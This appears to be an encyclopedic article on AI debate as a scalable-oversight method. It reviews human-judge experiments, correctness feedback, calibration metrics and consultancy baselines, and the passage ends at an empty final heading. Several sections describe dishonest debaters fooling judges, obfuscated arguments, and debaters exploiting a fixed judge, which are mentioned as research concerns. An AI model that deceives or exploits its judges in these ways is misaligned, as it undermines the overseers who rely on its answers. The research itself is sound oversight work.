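# Training human judges with correctness feedback in debate experiments

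## Debate experiments with human judges, and how judging is measured

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a less informed judge reads the exchange and decides which answer is correct, usually giving a probability. Researchers have tested debate with human judges, using both people and AI models as debaters. Some experimenters, but not all, give judges correctness feedback by telling them the right answer after the verdict. This feedback lets judges improve during the experiment, which changes what the experiment measures.

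### The proposal and its premise

Developers commonly train AI systems by having people rate their outputs. This works only if the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having a second system look for flaws. Both systems see the question and state an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human picks the winner. Only one can win, so each system has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

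In their example, two debaters argue about where someone should go on holiday. One says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge could not have listed every consideration in advance, but can weigh the one the debaters dispute.

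The scheme assumes that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Counting primes shows why that might be true. Suppose Alice gives a false figure for the number of primes below about a million. Bob asks her to split the figure between the lower and upper halves of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob names it. They repeat this with the half he names, and Alice has to tell a new lie at each split while Bob only has to identify a wrong half. After about twenty splits, they are arguing over whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check without counting any primes.

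Irving and colleagues generalised this into a theorem. With optimal play, a judge limited to feasible (polynomial-time) computation can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a modest amount of memory however long the computation takes. They present this as an analogy. The judge in the proof is an algorithm that applies its rule without error, whereas people tend to accept arguments for what they already believe, so experiments are needed to test whether the premise holds for them. Later work, which *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) recounts, also identified a way for the premise to fail, called "obfuscated arguments", in which a dishonest debater builds a chain of reasoning so long and tangled that the honest one has no short rebuttal.

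### Known answers and hidden texts

Debate is meant for questions whose answers the supervisor does not know, but an experiment needs questions whose answers someone knows, so that the verdicts can be scored. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual solution, called sandwiching, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed. Non-experts work with a system that outperforms them on some task, and experts give no help until the end, when they mark the results. Debate experiments generally use a simpler version, in which an existing answer key replaces the experts.

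The experimenter then assigns the honest debater to argue for the correct answer and the dishonest debater to argue for an incorrect one. In the original game, both debaters choose their own answers and may agree. Irving and colleagues recommended assigning sides in experiments because human debaters might otherwise both tell the truth out of habit. They reasoned that if the honest debater can beat any liar, then honesty is the winning strategy.

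In 2018 few systems outclassed people at reasoning, so Irving and colleagues suggested creating the gap in expertise through knowledge instead, by giving debaters information that the judge cannot see. Experiments with this design, called information asymmetry, usually use *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a dataset of 6,737 multiple-choice questions about stories and articles averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). One group of checkers had 45 seconds per question, enough to skim or search for a phrase, and another group had unlimited time. A question counts as hard if most of the hurried readers missed it and the unhurried ones got it right, and about half of the questions are hard by this definition. On these, careful readers match the answer key 89.1% of the time, so even a judge with the whole text would fall short of 100%.

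Debate experimenters typically take hard questions about old science-fiction stories and keep two options, the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, so a judge who guesses will be right about half the time. The debaters read the story, but the judge sees only the short quotations they choose to show, which software checks against the text. General knowledge barely helps because the stories are invented. Hiding the story from the judge probably matters. In earlier debates on questions from the QuALITY dataset, judges could read the story for a few minutes, and debate did not improve their accuracy. Later researchers who hid the story entirely did find an improvement, but their debates were also longer and let the judge ask questions.

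Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, call hiding the story from judges an artificial way to create a gap in expertise, because future systems will also differ from people in mathematics, logic and creativity. A well-chosen quotation can settle a dispute about a plot, but there may be no equivalent for a long proof. In their experiments, AI judges did better with debate than when answering alone on tasks with a hidden text, but results on other tasks were mixed.

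There is some evidence that debate can help human judges even when no text is hidden from them. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had AI models debate little-known scientific and technological developments. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before reading a debate to 57.6% after it, which is still not far above chance. Accuracy started low because the study was designed so that about half the judges began with a false belief about the topic.

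### Consultancy as the comparison

A judge may do well after a debate simply because they were shown the right passages. To separate that effect from the effect of having an opponent, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced consultancy in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, the New York University study that gave feedback after every debate. In consultancy, a single expert, the consultant, argues for one answer, which is correct half the time. The consultant can still quote passages and the judge may ask questions, but there is no opponent. A judge who always believes the consultant, or never does, will be right 50% of the time.

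Michael and colleagues intended consultancy to represent a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard technique in which human ratings guide a model's training. If raters cannot tell true from false, the technique rewards whatever sounds true. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares consultancy to everyday use, where one person decides whether to accept one model's answer.

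Kenton and colleagues point out, however, that a consultant who is wrong half the time is a weak baseline for debate, and that beating a judge who answers alone would be stronger evidence. A debate result is therefore most informative when the experimenter reports both comparisons.

### Accuracy, calibration and two ways to score them

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are correct. It doesn't measure how sure the judge was, which a supervisor also needs to know, if only to decide which verdicts to recheck. Calibration is how closely a judge's stated confidence matches the share of verdicts that are correct at that confidence. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) gives the standard example of a weather forecaster, who is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days forecast to have a 70% chance of rain.

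Take ten invented verdicts by one judge, grouped by the confidence the judge stated in the chosen answer.

| Stated confidence | Verdicts | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3 | 2 | 67% | 7 points too low |
| 80% | 3 | 2 | 67% | 13 points too high |
| 90% | 4 | 3 | 75% | 15 points too high |

Seven of the ten are correct, so accuracy is 70%. Average confidence is 78%, so the judge is somewhat overconfident overall.

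Expected calibration error (ECE) puts a number on the mismatch. It sorts the verdicts into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by its bin's share of all verdicts:

ECE = Σ (verdicts in bin ÷ all verdicts) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

With bins ten points wide, each row of the table has its own bin. The three rows contribute 0.02 (0.3 × 0.067), 0.04 (0.3 × 0.133) and 0.06 (0.4 × 0.15), which add up to an ECE of 0.12, where zero would be perfect.

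The Brier score, which doesn't use bins, is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a correct verdict as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A correct verdict at 90% contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and a wrong one at 90% contributes 0.9² = 0.81. The ten verdicts add up to 2.24, giving a Brier score of 0.224. Lower is better, and a judge who said 50% every time would score 0.25, so this judge did only slightly better than that.

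The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, which means that judges can expect the best score when they state the probability they actually believe. If a judge believes an answer has probability q but states p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), where lower is better. This is smallest when p equals q.

A fall in ECE after feedback need not mean that anyone has become better at judging debates, and ECE can rank judges differently from the Brier score. Suppose the judge learns nothing about spotting lies, but learns that about seven in ten verdicts are right and from then on reports 70% confidence every time. Accuracy stays at 70%, ECE falls from 0.12 to zero, and the Brier score improves a little, to 0.21. Now suppose another judge gets all ten verdicts right but also reports 70% confidence each time. That judge has an ECE of 0.30, much the worst of the three cases, and a Brier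 score of 0.09, much the best. A lower Brier score is also ambiguous, since it can come from better calibration or from better discrimination between true and false answers.

ECE is also sensitive to the choice of bins, as Pavlovic warns. Putting all ten of the original verdicts into one wide bin lowers it from 0.12 to 0.08, because the underconfidence at 60% cancels part of the overconfidence at higher levels. When a bin holds few verdicts, even a perfectly calibrated judge would show some error. With three verdicts at 60%, for example, the share correct can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100%. Debate experiments with people often have only a few dozen to a couple of hundred verdicts per condition, so small differences in ECE between conditions deserve little weight.

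### Fixed and learning judges

A fixed judge keeps the same way of judging throughout an experiment, while a learning judge keeps improving from feedback. A fixed judge makes it easier to compare protocols fairly. Suppose a judge is right 70% of the time in the first half of a study and 80% in the second, on debates and consultancies alike. If three quarters of the consultancies fall in the first half and three quarters of the debates in the second, consultancy averages 72.5% and debate 77.5%, and the five-point gap comes entirely from the judge's improvement. Randomizing the order addresses this problem, but judges may still learn one format faster than the other.

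A more basic objection to correctness feedback is that it requires knowing the right answer, which a supervisor will not. In a small experiment by Irving and colleagues, two programs argued over which digit an image showed, revealing six pixels in total to a third program acting as judge. The researchers trained the judge beforehand and then held it fixed. They wrote that training the judge and debaters together would be a particularly bad test, since it assumes knowledge of the truth during the game. Bowman and colleagues likewise want oversight techniques that work on the first attempt, with "no grounded feedback" from experts.

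Debate's theoretical guarantees apply at a Nash equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing strategy alone, and offer little basis for predicting how beginners will play. Kenton and colleagues note that the guarantees apply only once the debaters have converged in training against the judge's signal. A judge may fall for a trick in their third debate that would be obvious by their thirtieth, so a study with inexperienced judges could underestimate how well debate works. Irving and colleagues acknowledged that people might judge better with teaching or practice. Michael and colleagues gave their judges feedback in the hope of getting as close to equilibrium as a limited number of debates would allow.

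Training the judge leads to a slightly different equilibrium, though. In the 2018 analysis only the debaters adapt and the judge is in effect part of the rules, so the theorem does not cover a judge who also learns. But debaters can more easily learn to exploit a judge who never changes. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a study of training with AI judges, describes exploitation of the judge as the default outcome unless the designers restrict the debaters, for instance with word limits. Accuracy measured before debaters have found a fixed judge's weaknesses may overstate how accurate that judge will be later.

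Judges who are not told the correct answers can still change how they judge, because they can learn from reading one debate after another. Carro and colleagues prevented this by giving each participant a single debate, which meant that all their judges were novices. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) took a middle course in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, giving judges feedback only during an initial training phase.

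## The New York University experiment: the answer revealed after every debate

Michael and colleagues gave feedback throughout their study, which ran from February to August 2023. At the end of every session, the participants learned which answer was correct.

The researchers wanted to see how well debate works with skilled debaters, who would stand in for future AI systems. Bowman (2023), the study's senior author, explained in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* that the first experiments used people because language models at the time could barely handle questions about long stories. The 19 participants were 12 undergraduates from the university's debate team, six members of the research team, and a master's student who had spent six years studying Jewish legal reasoning. All the undergraduates and three of the researchers had at least a year of experience in competitive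 debate. Participants served as both debaters and judges, so a judge had probably argued for wrong answers too, and may have learned as much from that as from feedback.

The researchers took questions from the hard part of QuALITY, keeping only those that every reader without a time limit had answered correctly and that needed more than a sentence or two of context, so that one quotation would seldom settle a debate. Usually two or three participants read a given story and debated it while the others judged, and nobody judged more than one question per story. Judges had little to go on beforehand, and in 91% of debates their opening probabilities lay between 45% and 55%.

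People judged in all four conditions: debate and consultancy, each with either human or GPT-4 experts. The researchers didn't add consultancy until June or GPT-4 until July, so judges had more practice when they came to those conditions.

### One debate from start to finish

One published transcript is about "The Cool War", a story in which a Soviet spy named Pashkov sells ammunition to two Cuban agents in Stockholm. The question is why he does it. The correct answer is that he wants scapegoats for his own plans, and the incorrect one is that he wants the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans.

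The judge goes first, giving a probability for each answer before reading any arguments. This judge chose 50% for each.

Both debaters then write an opening statement without seeing the other's. Each has 750 characters, of which up to 250 can be quotations. The researchers chose simultaneous openings during pilot sessions so that neither side could frame the dispute first and the dishonest debater would have to invent a story without knowing what the honest one would say. In this debate, the honest debater quoted a report of the Cubans' arrest, in which they protested that a fat little Russian had framed them. The dishonest debater also had a good quotation, in which Pashkov tells the Cubans just before the sale, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States."

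The judge then responds, and can comment, ask questions and demand evidence. The judge must also give updated probabilities, which the debaters can see. In this debate the judge moved to 70% for the wrong answer, complaining that the honest debater's evidence did not mention arms, although it did. The judge asked the honest debater what an ambulance in the quotation had to do with Pashkov's plan, and asked the dishonest debater to quote the whole conversation about the sale.

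From the second round on, the debaters take turns, which makes the argument easier to follow. The judge sees neither speech until both are submitted, because dishonest debaters often take longer to write and the delay could reveal which debater is dishonest. The honest debater pointed out the misreading, and the judge admitted it, moved to 60% for the correct answer and asked again for the full conversation. In the third round, the honest debater quoted a passage in which Pashkov leaves an invoice, taken from the Cubans, on the front seat of a stolen car, and noted that the conversation about the sale comes earlier in the story. The dishonest debater supplied more of that conversation but did not address the invoice.

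At each turn, the judge either continues the debate for another round or gives a final verdict. This judge stopped after the third round, assigning 99% probability to the correct answer. The researchers had tried letting the debaters decide when to finish, but those debates often ended too early because honest debaters overestimated how convincing they had been.

After the judge ends the debate, all participants see the correct answer and fill in a survey. Judges explain why they were right or wrong and rate from 1 to 5 how sound their reasoning looks in retrospect, given what they knew at the time. They also rate each debater's evidence and describe any demands they made to influence the debaters. The debaters say why they won or lost and whether the judge decided for the right reasons. Everyone can guess who else took part, and they can see the names only after submitting the form. Over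 several months, a judge could learn which colleagues had fooled them and how.

The researchers paid judges by the hour, regardless of results. To give participants a reason to do well, they kept three leaderboards, ranking people by average score as judge, as honest debater and as dishonest debater. Bowman described the rewards as "cookies and praise". Partway through the study, when participants were experienced with human debates, the researchers began holding regular feedback sessions where the group reviewed debates that had gone wrong.

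### Why the judges learned the answer

Michael and colleagues explain in a footnote that they gave judges feedback to help them learn from their mistakes. They wanted this to bring play closer to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

Suppose judges start out trusting whichever debater quotes more. Dishonest debaters will respond by filling their allowance with irrelevant quotations. Judges who discover that they were fooled will start checking whether a quotation bears on the question, and dishonest debaters will have to find a more effective tactic. The equilibrium is where this process stops. Revealing the answer should help judges adapt faster, because a judge who never learns that their trust was misplaced has little reason to change.

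Michael and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest strategy strong enough to defeat debate may exist, and that their debaters may have failed to find it or given up too easily. If so, the judges did well partly because the dishonest debaters argued badly. The researchers doubt that human debaters can settle the question, and suggest that it may take AI debaters trained much more intensively to win.

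An audience member at Bowman's talk suggested that reaching the equilibrium might not be good either, because if people have blind spots, the dishonest debater at equilibrium hides mistakes in them. Bowman agreed that this was a real worry, but he expected that a careful judge who kept losing to the same fallacy, and had it pointed out each time, would eventually stop falling for it. He also said that he did not have much evidence on the matter, and that if some flaws in human reasoning cannot be trained away, "then none of this works". His answer depends on correctness feedback, since a judge has to know that they lost.

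According to the footnote, correctness feedback may not be available once a debate system is in use, so the plan is to give it beforehand. Bowman's slides describe judges who receive feedback "in a training domain", where someone can check the answers, before they move to harder subjects where nobody can. In Michael and colleagues' proposed version, skilled judges receive calibration training and continuous feedback, their verdicts help train an AI judge, and AI debaters then practise against that AI judge while people continue to check it. Both versions rely on what judges learn in one domain carrying over to another. The experiment could not test this, because every question was about a science-fiction story. One of the researchers mentioned the single domain as a caveat in a later talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*.

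Judges had to predict which option the question's author had marked as correct, and that option was not always the true answer. One question asked for the specialities of two doctors, Red and Green, and offered "blood, brain" or "unknown". The debater arguing for "blood, brain" began by saying that neither option was right, and quoted a passage showing that the specialities were medicine and surgery. The judge, who was very confused, put 60% on "unknown" and was then told that this was correct.

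After each debate, the debaters, who had read the story, rated whether the answer marked correct was really right. They called it wholly arguable 10% of the time and leaned towards calling it wrong another 3% of the time. From these ratings, the researchers estimated that even an ideal judge would match the answer key only about 92.5% of the time. So the feedback sometimes marked judges wrong after good reasoning or right after bad reasoning, which would have made it harder to learn from.

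The instructions also let judges decide what counted as evidence of dishonesty. Irving and colleagues had originally proposed that a debater caught lying should lose. Michael and colleagues dropped that rule because honest debaters sometimes misread the story, and also to see what norms would develop. Judges still came to penalise obvious lies heavily.

### The scoring rule

The judge's score for a session is

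S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the final probability the judge gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. The logarithm is 0 at 100%, −1 at 50% and −3.32 at 10%, so the best possible score is zero. Confident mistakes are very expensive. A judge who puts 99% on the wrong answer scores −6.64 before any deduction for length, while one who puts 60% on it scores −1.32.

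Like the Brier score, this is a proper scoring rule, so judges score best on average when they report the probability they actually believe. If a judge believes an answer has a 70% chance of being right but reports 90%, the exaggeration lowers their score by 0.22 points on average, more than the penalty for four extra rounds. The length penalty does not affect this incentive, because it is the same whatever probability the judge reports. While deciding, judges could see a bar graph of the score they would receive if each answer were correct.

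The penalty is there because the debaters could otherwise quote the entire story, round by round, until the judge knew as much as they did. Two debaters can reveal at most about 1.8% of an average story in each round. The researchers chose 0.05 by considering a judge who is 90% confident. If that judge is well calibrated, the expected score before deductions is

0.9 × log₂(0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1) ≈ −0.47

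and at 92% it is about −0.40. The gain of 0.07 is more than the 0.05 that a round costs, so a rise of two percentage points repays one more round.

The two-point example makes continuing look more attractive than it is. A calibrated judge at 90% cannot expect to become more confident in that answer on average, since a judge who expected this should be more confident already. The next round may strengthen or weaken their view, and the expected gain depends on how far it is likely to move them. If it will leave them at 95% or 85% with equal chance, the expected gain is only 0.02, and they should stop. If it will leave them at 98% or 82%, the gain is 0.06, just enough to offset the penalty for another round. The break-even point is a swing of seven or eight points in either direction for a judge at 90%, and about 13 points for a judge at 50%. Judges still often stopped too early, and Michael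 and colleagues suspect that they had failed to account for how the time and effort of another round would deter judges.

The scoring rule for debaters is simpler. Each debater's score is the logarithm of the judge's final probability for that debater's answer. The rule has no penalty for length, because a penalty would have let a debater who expected to lose improve their score by losing sooner.

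The question about Pashkov, which the researchers ran in all four conditions, shows how the scores work. They picked it because human debate succeeded on it and human consultancy failed, so it is not a typical case. In the human debate, which lasted three rounds, the judge scored about −0.16, nearly all of it the penalty for length. In the human consultancy, the consultant argued for the wrong answer. The judge suspected the consultant of withholding evidence, kept asking for more over 11 rounds, and then put 60% on the wrong answer, scoring −1.87. In the GPT-4 debate, two copies of the model kept returning to the same quotation for seven rounds. The judge called the debate circular and stopped at 65% for the correct answer, scoring −0.97. A GPT-4 consultant arguing for the correct answer convinced its judge in three rounds, and the judge scored −0.16.

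### Accuracy and calibration

Michael and colleagues collected 413 sessions in total.

| Condition | Sessions | Accuracy | Average rounds | Average judge score | Final ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 | 0.11 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 | 0.17 |
| AI debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 | 0.16 |
| AI consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 | 0.17 |

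Judges were right about ten percentage points more often after human debates than after human consultancies. The difference is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), and its rough 95% interval is about zero to 21 points. The usual test assumes that sessions are independent, but these sessions shared stories, questions and participants. When the researchers allowed for differences between individual judges, the result remained barely significant (p = 0.049). Neither AI condition differed significantly from any other condition.

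Debates were also 68% as long as consultancies. An average round of human debate moved the judge 0.09 points closer to the correct answer on the scoring scale, which is more than the 0.05-point penalty for each round. In the other three conditions, an average round moved the judge 0.01 points closer or less. Judges in those conditions would have averaged a higher score by declaring 50% at the start and stopping there, which scores −1.

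None of these figures measures the effect of feedback, because every judge received it and the researchers published no curve of accuracy over time. The 84% figure combines early and late debates, although Bowman described it as the level that judges reached towards the later stages. Michael, Rein and Bowman (2023) put the data in the university's public archive, so others could look for a trend.

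The judges were overconfident after human debates. When they were at least 95% sure of an answer, they were right 88% of the time. Bowman said that judges confidently chose the wrong answer on 6 or 7% of the questions, even though participants had come in for several hours a week over several months and had talked at length about how to judge carefully. He doubted that any easy improvements were left.

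This overconfidence lowered the judges' leaderboard scores. If the judges of human debates had chosen the same answers and stopped at the same times, but reported 84% confidence in every verdict, their average score would have been about −0.77 instead of −0.89. Judges in the other conditions would also have scored better by always reporting a confidence equal to their condition's accuracy. Nobody knew these accuracy figures in advance, so the judges could not have followed this strategy exactly. Still, they scored worse than they would have with a single fixed confidence, even though they could see a bar graph of possible scores and learned the result every time.

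Michael and colleagues found that final verdicts had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) in human debate, at 0.11, compared with 0.16 to 0.17 in the other conditions. They also plotted calibration using the probabilities from every turn, which gives more data. Below 90% confidence, judges tended to be underconfident in human debates and overconfident in human consultancies, and above 90% they were overconfident in every condition. Debate may well help with calibration, but the difference in final ECE is weak evidence for this because small samples tend to inflate ECE, and human debate had far more verdicts than any other condition.

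### GPT-4 as the expert

The AI results come from an old and fairly weak debater, GPT-4. It ranked first in model capabilities for about a year after its release in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Decoder reports that the top position has changed hands 17 times since another model overtook GPT-4 in February 2024. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew the version used in the experiment, according to a company notice quoted in the forum thread *Open AI model gpt-4-32k-0314 can not be accessed*, so other researchers can no longer repeat the AI conditions exactly through OpenAI's service.

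GPT-4 received the rules, the full story and two sample debates or consultancies, but argued poorly. It used less than half as much quoted evidence per round as the human experts. In AI debates, 35% of the quoted material had already appeared, compared with 3% in human debates. Judges rated its engagement with its opponent's arguments 1.6 out of 5, compared with 2.5 for the human experts. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 was not yet skilled enough at deception or argument for debate to make a difference, and that better prompting might have improved its performance.

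They draw a more hopeful conclusion from comparing GPT-4 with people, who were the more skilled experts. Judges' accuracy was higher with human experts than with GPT-4 in debate (84% versus 78%) and lower in consultancy (74% versus 80%). If that pattern continued, debate would become more useful as AI systems improved. But the comparison covers only two levels of skill, and neither difference is statistically significant by itself. People and GPT-4 also differ in more than skill. GPT-4's developers had trained it to be helpful and honest, which may have made it an unusually bad liar.

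### Differences between judges

Some participants judged much better than others. The best two made no mistakes in the 36 human debates they judged between them, and everyone in the top half was right at least 90% of the time. Luck accounts for some of this, because when 19 people each judge a handful of debates, a few will have perfect records by chance. The researchers' statistical model, which is meant to separate skill from luck, gives a narrower range. It estimates that in human debate a typical judge is right about 86% of the time, compared with 90% for a judge one standard deviation better and 79% for a judge one standard deviation worse.

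Judges' skill appears to have varied far more in AI consultancy, where the same model gives a range of accuracy from about 52%, barely better than guessing, to 97%. The estimate is rough because it is based on only 76 sessions, but it suggests that only some judges had worked out how to handle GPT-4.

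## Debate studies that limited or withheld feedback

Unlike the New York University researchers, Khan and colleagues stopped giving judges feedback after initial training, "to reduce learning effects". Between November 2023 and January 2024 they ran ten experiments with human judges, changing the debaters, prompts and word limits between experiments. If the judges had kept improving, each new version of the debate could have looked better than the last for that reason alone.

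### Choosing judges without the answer key

Khan and colleagues recruited 30 people through Pareto, a platform for hiring annotators, and kept 21 after a training phase and a test phase. They picked people who tended to agree with the other judges and explained their verdicts well, rather than simply the most accurate. A supervisor with no answer key could choose judges this way. The weakness is that people who fall for the same trick also agree with each other, although their written explanations may reveal the mistake.

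These judges still had a lot of practice. Before the main test, they gave 2,362 verdicts in seven pilot batches, or more than 100 each if the 21 judges shared them equally. Their training may also have been long, since about 2,160 of the 6,476 judgements Khan and colleagues collected fall outside the pilots, the main test and the two experiments that followed.

### The main test: 953 judgements on 47 questions

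For the main test, each judge had four weeks to answer 47 questions, each about a different story. GPT-4-Turbo argued both sides. In each round it produced 16 versions of an argument, and the researchers' software used the one that another copy of the model, standing in for the judge, rated most persuasive. Debates and consultancies both lasted three rounds and had the same 900-word limit. In the static version, judges read a finished transcript. In the interactive version, they could comment and ask questions after each round.

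Judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. They were more accurate with debate in both the static version (p = 0.001) and the interactive one (p = 0.048). Letting judges ask questions made no difference to their accuracy in debates.

Judges with no transcript were right 60% of the time. This figure comes from a later run of 480 judgements on 24 other questions, so the 28-point gap between it and the accuracy with debate is approximate. The 953 verdicts also provide less information than 953 independent verdicts would, because four to eight judges assessed each question in each format. When an honest debater argued badly in a static debate, several judges read the same bad arguments.

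Khan and colleagues read the transcript of every session that ended in a wrong verdict and recorded the causes, sometimes several for one error. In 67% of the mistaken debate verdicts, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations. In 26%, the honest debater had not properly answered the other side. In 25%, the judge had misread something or missed key evidence. Other mistakes by judges, such as using invalid logic, relying on a wrong hunch or clicking the wrong answer, each appeared in 5% or fewer.

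These figures suggest that further feedback could have raised accuracy in debates only from 88% to about 92%, even if it had removed every error that involved a failing by the judge. The estimate relies on the researchers' reading of each case, and a very skilled judge might sometimes reach the right answer despite an honest debater's poor choice of quotations. Still, most of the possible improvement seems to have depended on the debaters.

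Judges may have had more to learn from feedback in consultancy than in debate. In 74% of the mistaken consultancy verdicts, the judge had failed to obtain the key evidence from a dishonest consultant, and in 14% the judge had sided with the consultant without any plausible evidence. Feedback might have taught judges to be warier of a consultant who avoids a question. If so, giving feedback throughout could have narrowed the gap between debate and consultancy, though nobody has tested this with these judges.

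### Underconfident judges

Judges stated their confidence on a scale from 5% to 95%. They were underconfident in debates, but their Brier scores were lower there than in consultancy. Khan and colleagues interpret the lower scores as a sign of better calibration, although some of the difference must come from higher accuracy.

The judges' confidence was useful for deciding which verdicts to trust. In static debates, 65% of verdicts had at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those were correct.

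The New York University judges, who received feedback throughout, were overconfident at the top of the scale. Comparing them with Khan's judges does not show that feedback caused this. Khan's judges could not go above 95%, so even a judge who never made a mistake would have looked underconfident. The debaters and how judges were paid may also have affected how sure people felt. The comparison does suggest that judges can give useful confidence ratings for weeks after feedback stops.

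### Earlier studies with feedback and no benefit from debate

Two earlier studies led from New York University did give judges feedback, and neither found that debate helped. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired writers to read a story and argue for one of two answers in at most 500 characters, with up to three quotations. Neither side responded to the other. The judges, 194 online workers, had 90 seconds to look through the arguments and the story. Those who had not answered by then had another 30 seconds to decide.

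The workers learned whether they were right as soon as they answered. The researchers hoped that this would help the workers improve and keep them interested. Workers also earned 40 cents for each correct answer on top of a 15-cent base payment, so they had a reason to pay attention to the feedback.

In other rounds, the workers saw the story alone or the story with the quotations but no arguments. About half of the questions had a wrong option that met both of the researchers' criteria for a tempting distractor. Accuracy on these questions was 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with the quotations added, and 71.7% with both quotations and arguments.

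Unlike Michael and colleagues, Parrish and colleagues also reported how accuracy changed with practice. Among workers who completed at least 50 tasks in a condition, accuracy rose by about four percentage points between the first ten tasks and the last ten. The rise was similar in all three conditions, including the one without arguments, so there is little sign that workers became better at judging arguments in particular. They may have become quicker at searching a story or got used to the task. Since everyone received feedback, it is also unclear whether practice alone would have produced the same rise.

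Some workers became suspicious. Of the 91 who answered a survey afterwards, 51 said they used the arguments and 21 said they ignored them, either from the start or after finding them too misleading. Workers' survey answers did not predict their accuracy.

The second study, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added a round of rebuttals. Unlike Khan and colleagues, the researchers selected judges for accuracy, starting with 32 freelancers and keeping the 16 who did best in a pilot. Judges in the pilot did not learn how accurate they had been until a few days after they finished. In the main study, judges saw after each question how much bonus they had earned, a change meant to help them calibrate their answers.

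Judges answered on a seven-position slider whose middle position meant abstaining. At first, a fully confident answer gained 60 cents if right and lost 60 cents if wrong, while abstaining always earned 15 cents. When judges were least sure and abstained, they therefore could not learn from the bonus alone which answer was correct.

The judges were more confident than the researchers had expected. Several said they avoided abstaining because they disliked seeming indecisive or thought they were supposed to pick an answer. Parrish and colleagues had originally set the bonuses so that abstaining paid best for a judge less than 60% sure. They raised this threshold to 75% and reminded judges that abstaining was far better than being wrong.

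After the bonuses changed, wrong answers among judges who had read both rounds of arguments fell from 20.7% to 13.3%, while abstentions rose from 7.1% to 22.0%. Their accuracy on the questions they answered rose from about 78% to 83%. Accuracy among judges who saw only the quotations also rose, from about 81% to 83%. None of these differences in accuracy was statistically significant. The judges also had more practice and feedback by the time the bonuses changed, so even a larger improvement would have been hard to attribute to any one cause. Under either bonus scheme, judges who read the arguments did no better than those who didn't.

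Feedback wasn't enough to make debate useful in these two studies, where judges could look at the story. That access probably mattered more than the judges' inability to question the debaters, because Khan's static debates didn't allow questions either and worked as well as the interactive ones.

In OpenAI's physics debates, which Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described in 2020, the researchers were looking for ways a dishonest debater could win, and they revised the rules when they found one. Because the format kept changing, these debates are a poor basis for comparing judges' accuracy across studies.

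### A few debates per judge: claims about COVID-19

In some later experiments, judges saw so few debates that they had little chance to learn. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. Half of the judges held mainstream views about the pandemic, and the other half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work.

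In Rahman and colleagues' study, judges first said whether they thought a claim was true and how confident they were. After three rounds of debate or consultancy with GPT-4o, they answered again and explained their decision. The researchers end their description of the interface there and do not mention telling judges the correct answer. On average, a judge completed 6.6 consultancies and 8.8 debates.

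Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate, and slipped from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. The Brier scores moved further apart.

| Format | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% | 0.272 | 0.231 |
| Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% | 0.266 | 0.335 |

Accuracy hardly changed in consultancy, so the Brier score must have worsened mostly because of the judges' confidence. A consultant could make judges surer of an answer without making them more likely to be right. In debate, the Brier score probably improved partly because of higher accuracy and partly because of better calibration.

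The absolute scores are harder to interpret. Before either format, these judges had worse Brier scores than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%. But the confidence scale ran from 0 to 100, and some judges rated the answer they had just chosen below 40. As a probability, that rating means the other answer is more likely, but the judge may only have meant "not very sure". Such ratings make the Brier score much worse when the chosen answer is right.

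The order of the study also favoured debate. All 68 judges did consultancies first, and the researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who engaged thoughtfully and reasoned clearly. Their accuracy before the debates was only slightly higher than before the consultancies, so they probably did not know much more about COVID-19. They may still have been better at questioning an AI model and weighing its answers. Practice in the consultancies, even without feedback, could account for part of debate's advantage.

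The advantage also varied with the judges' views. Among judges with mainstream views, accuracy was 15.2 percentage points higher after debate than after consultancy. Among the sceptics, the difference was 4.7 points, which was not statistically significant. Mainstream judges did especially badly in consultancy, where their accuracy fell from 63.4% to 56.0%.

### One debate per judge

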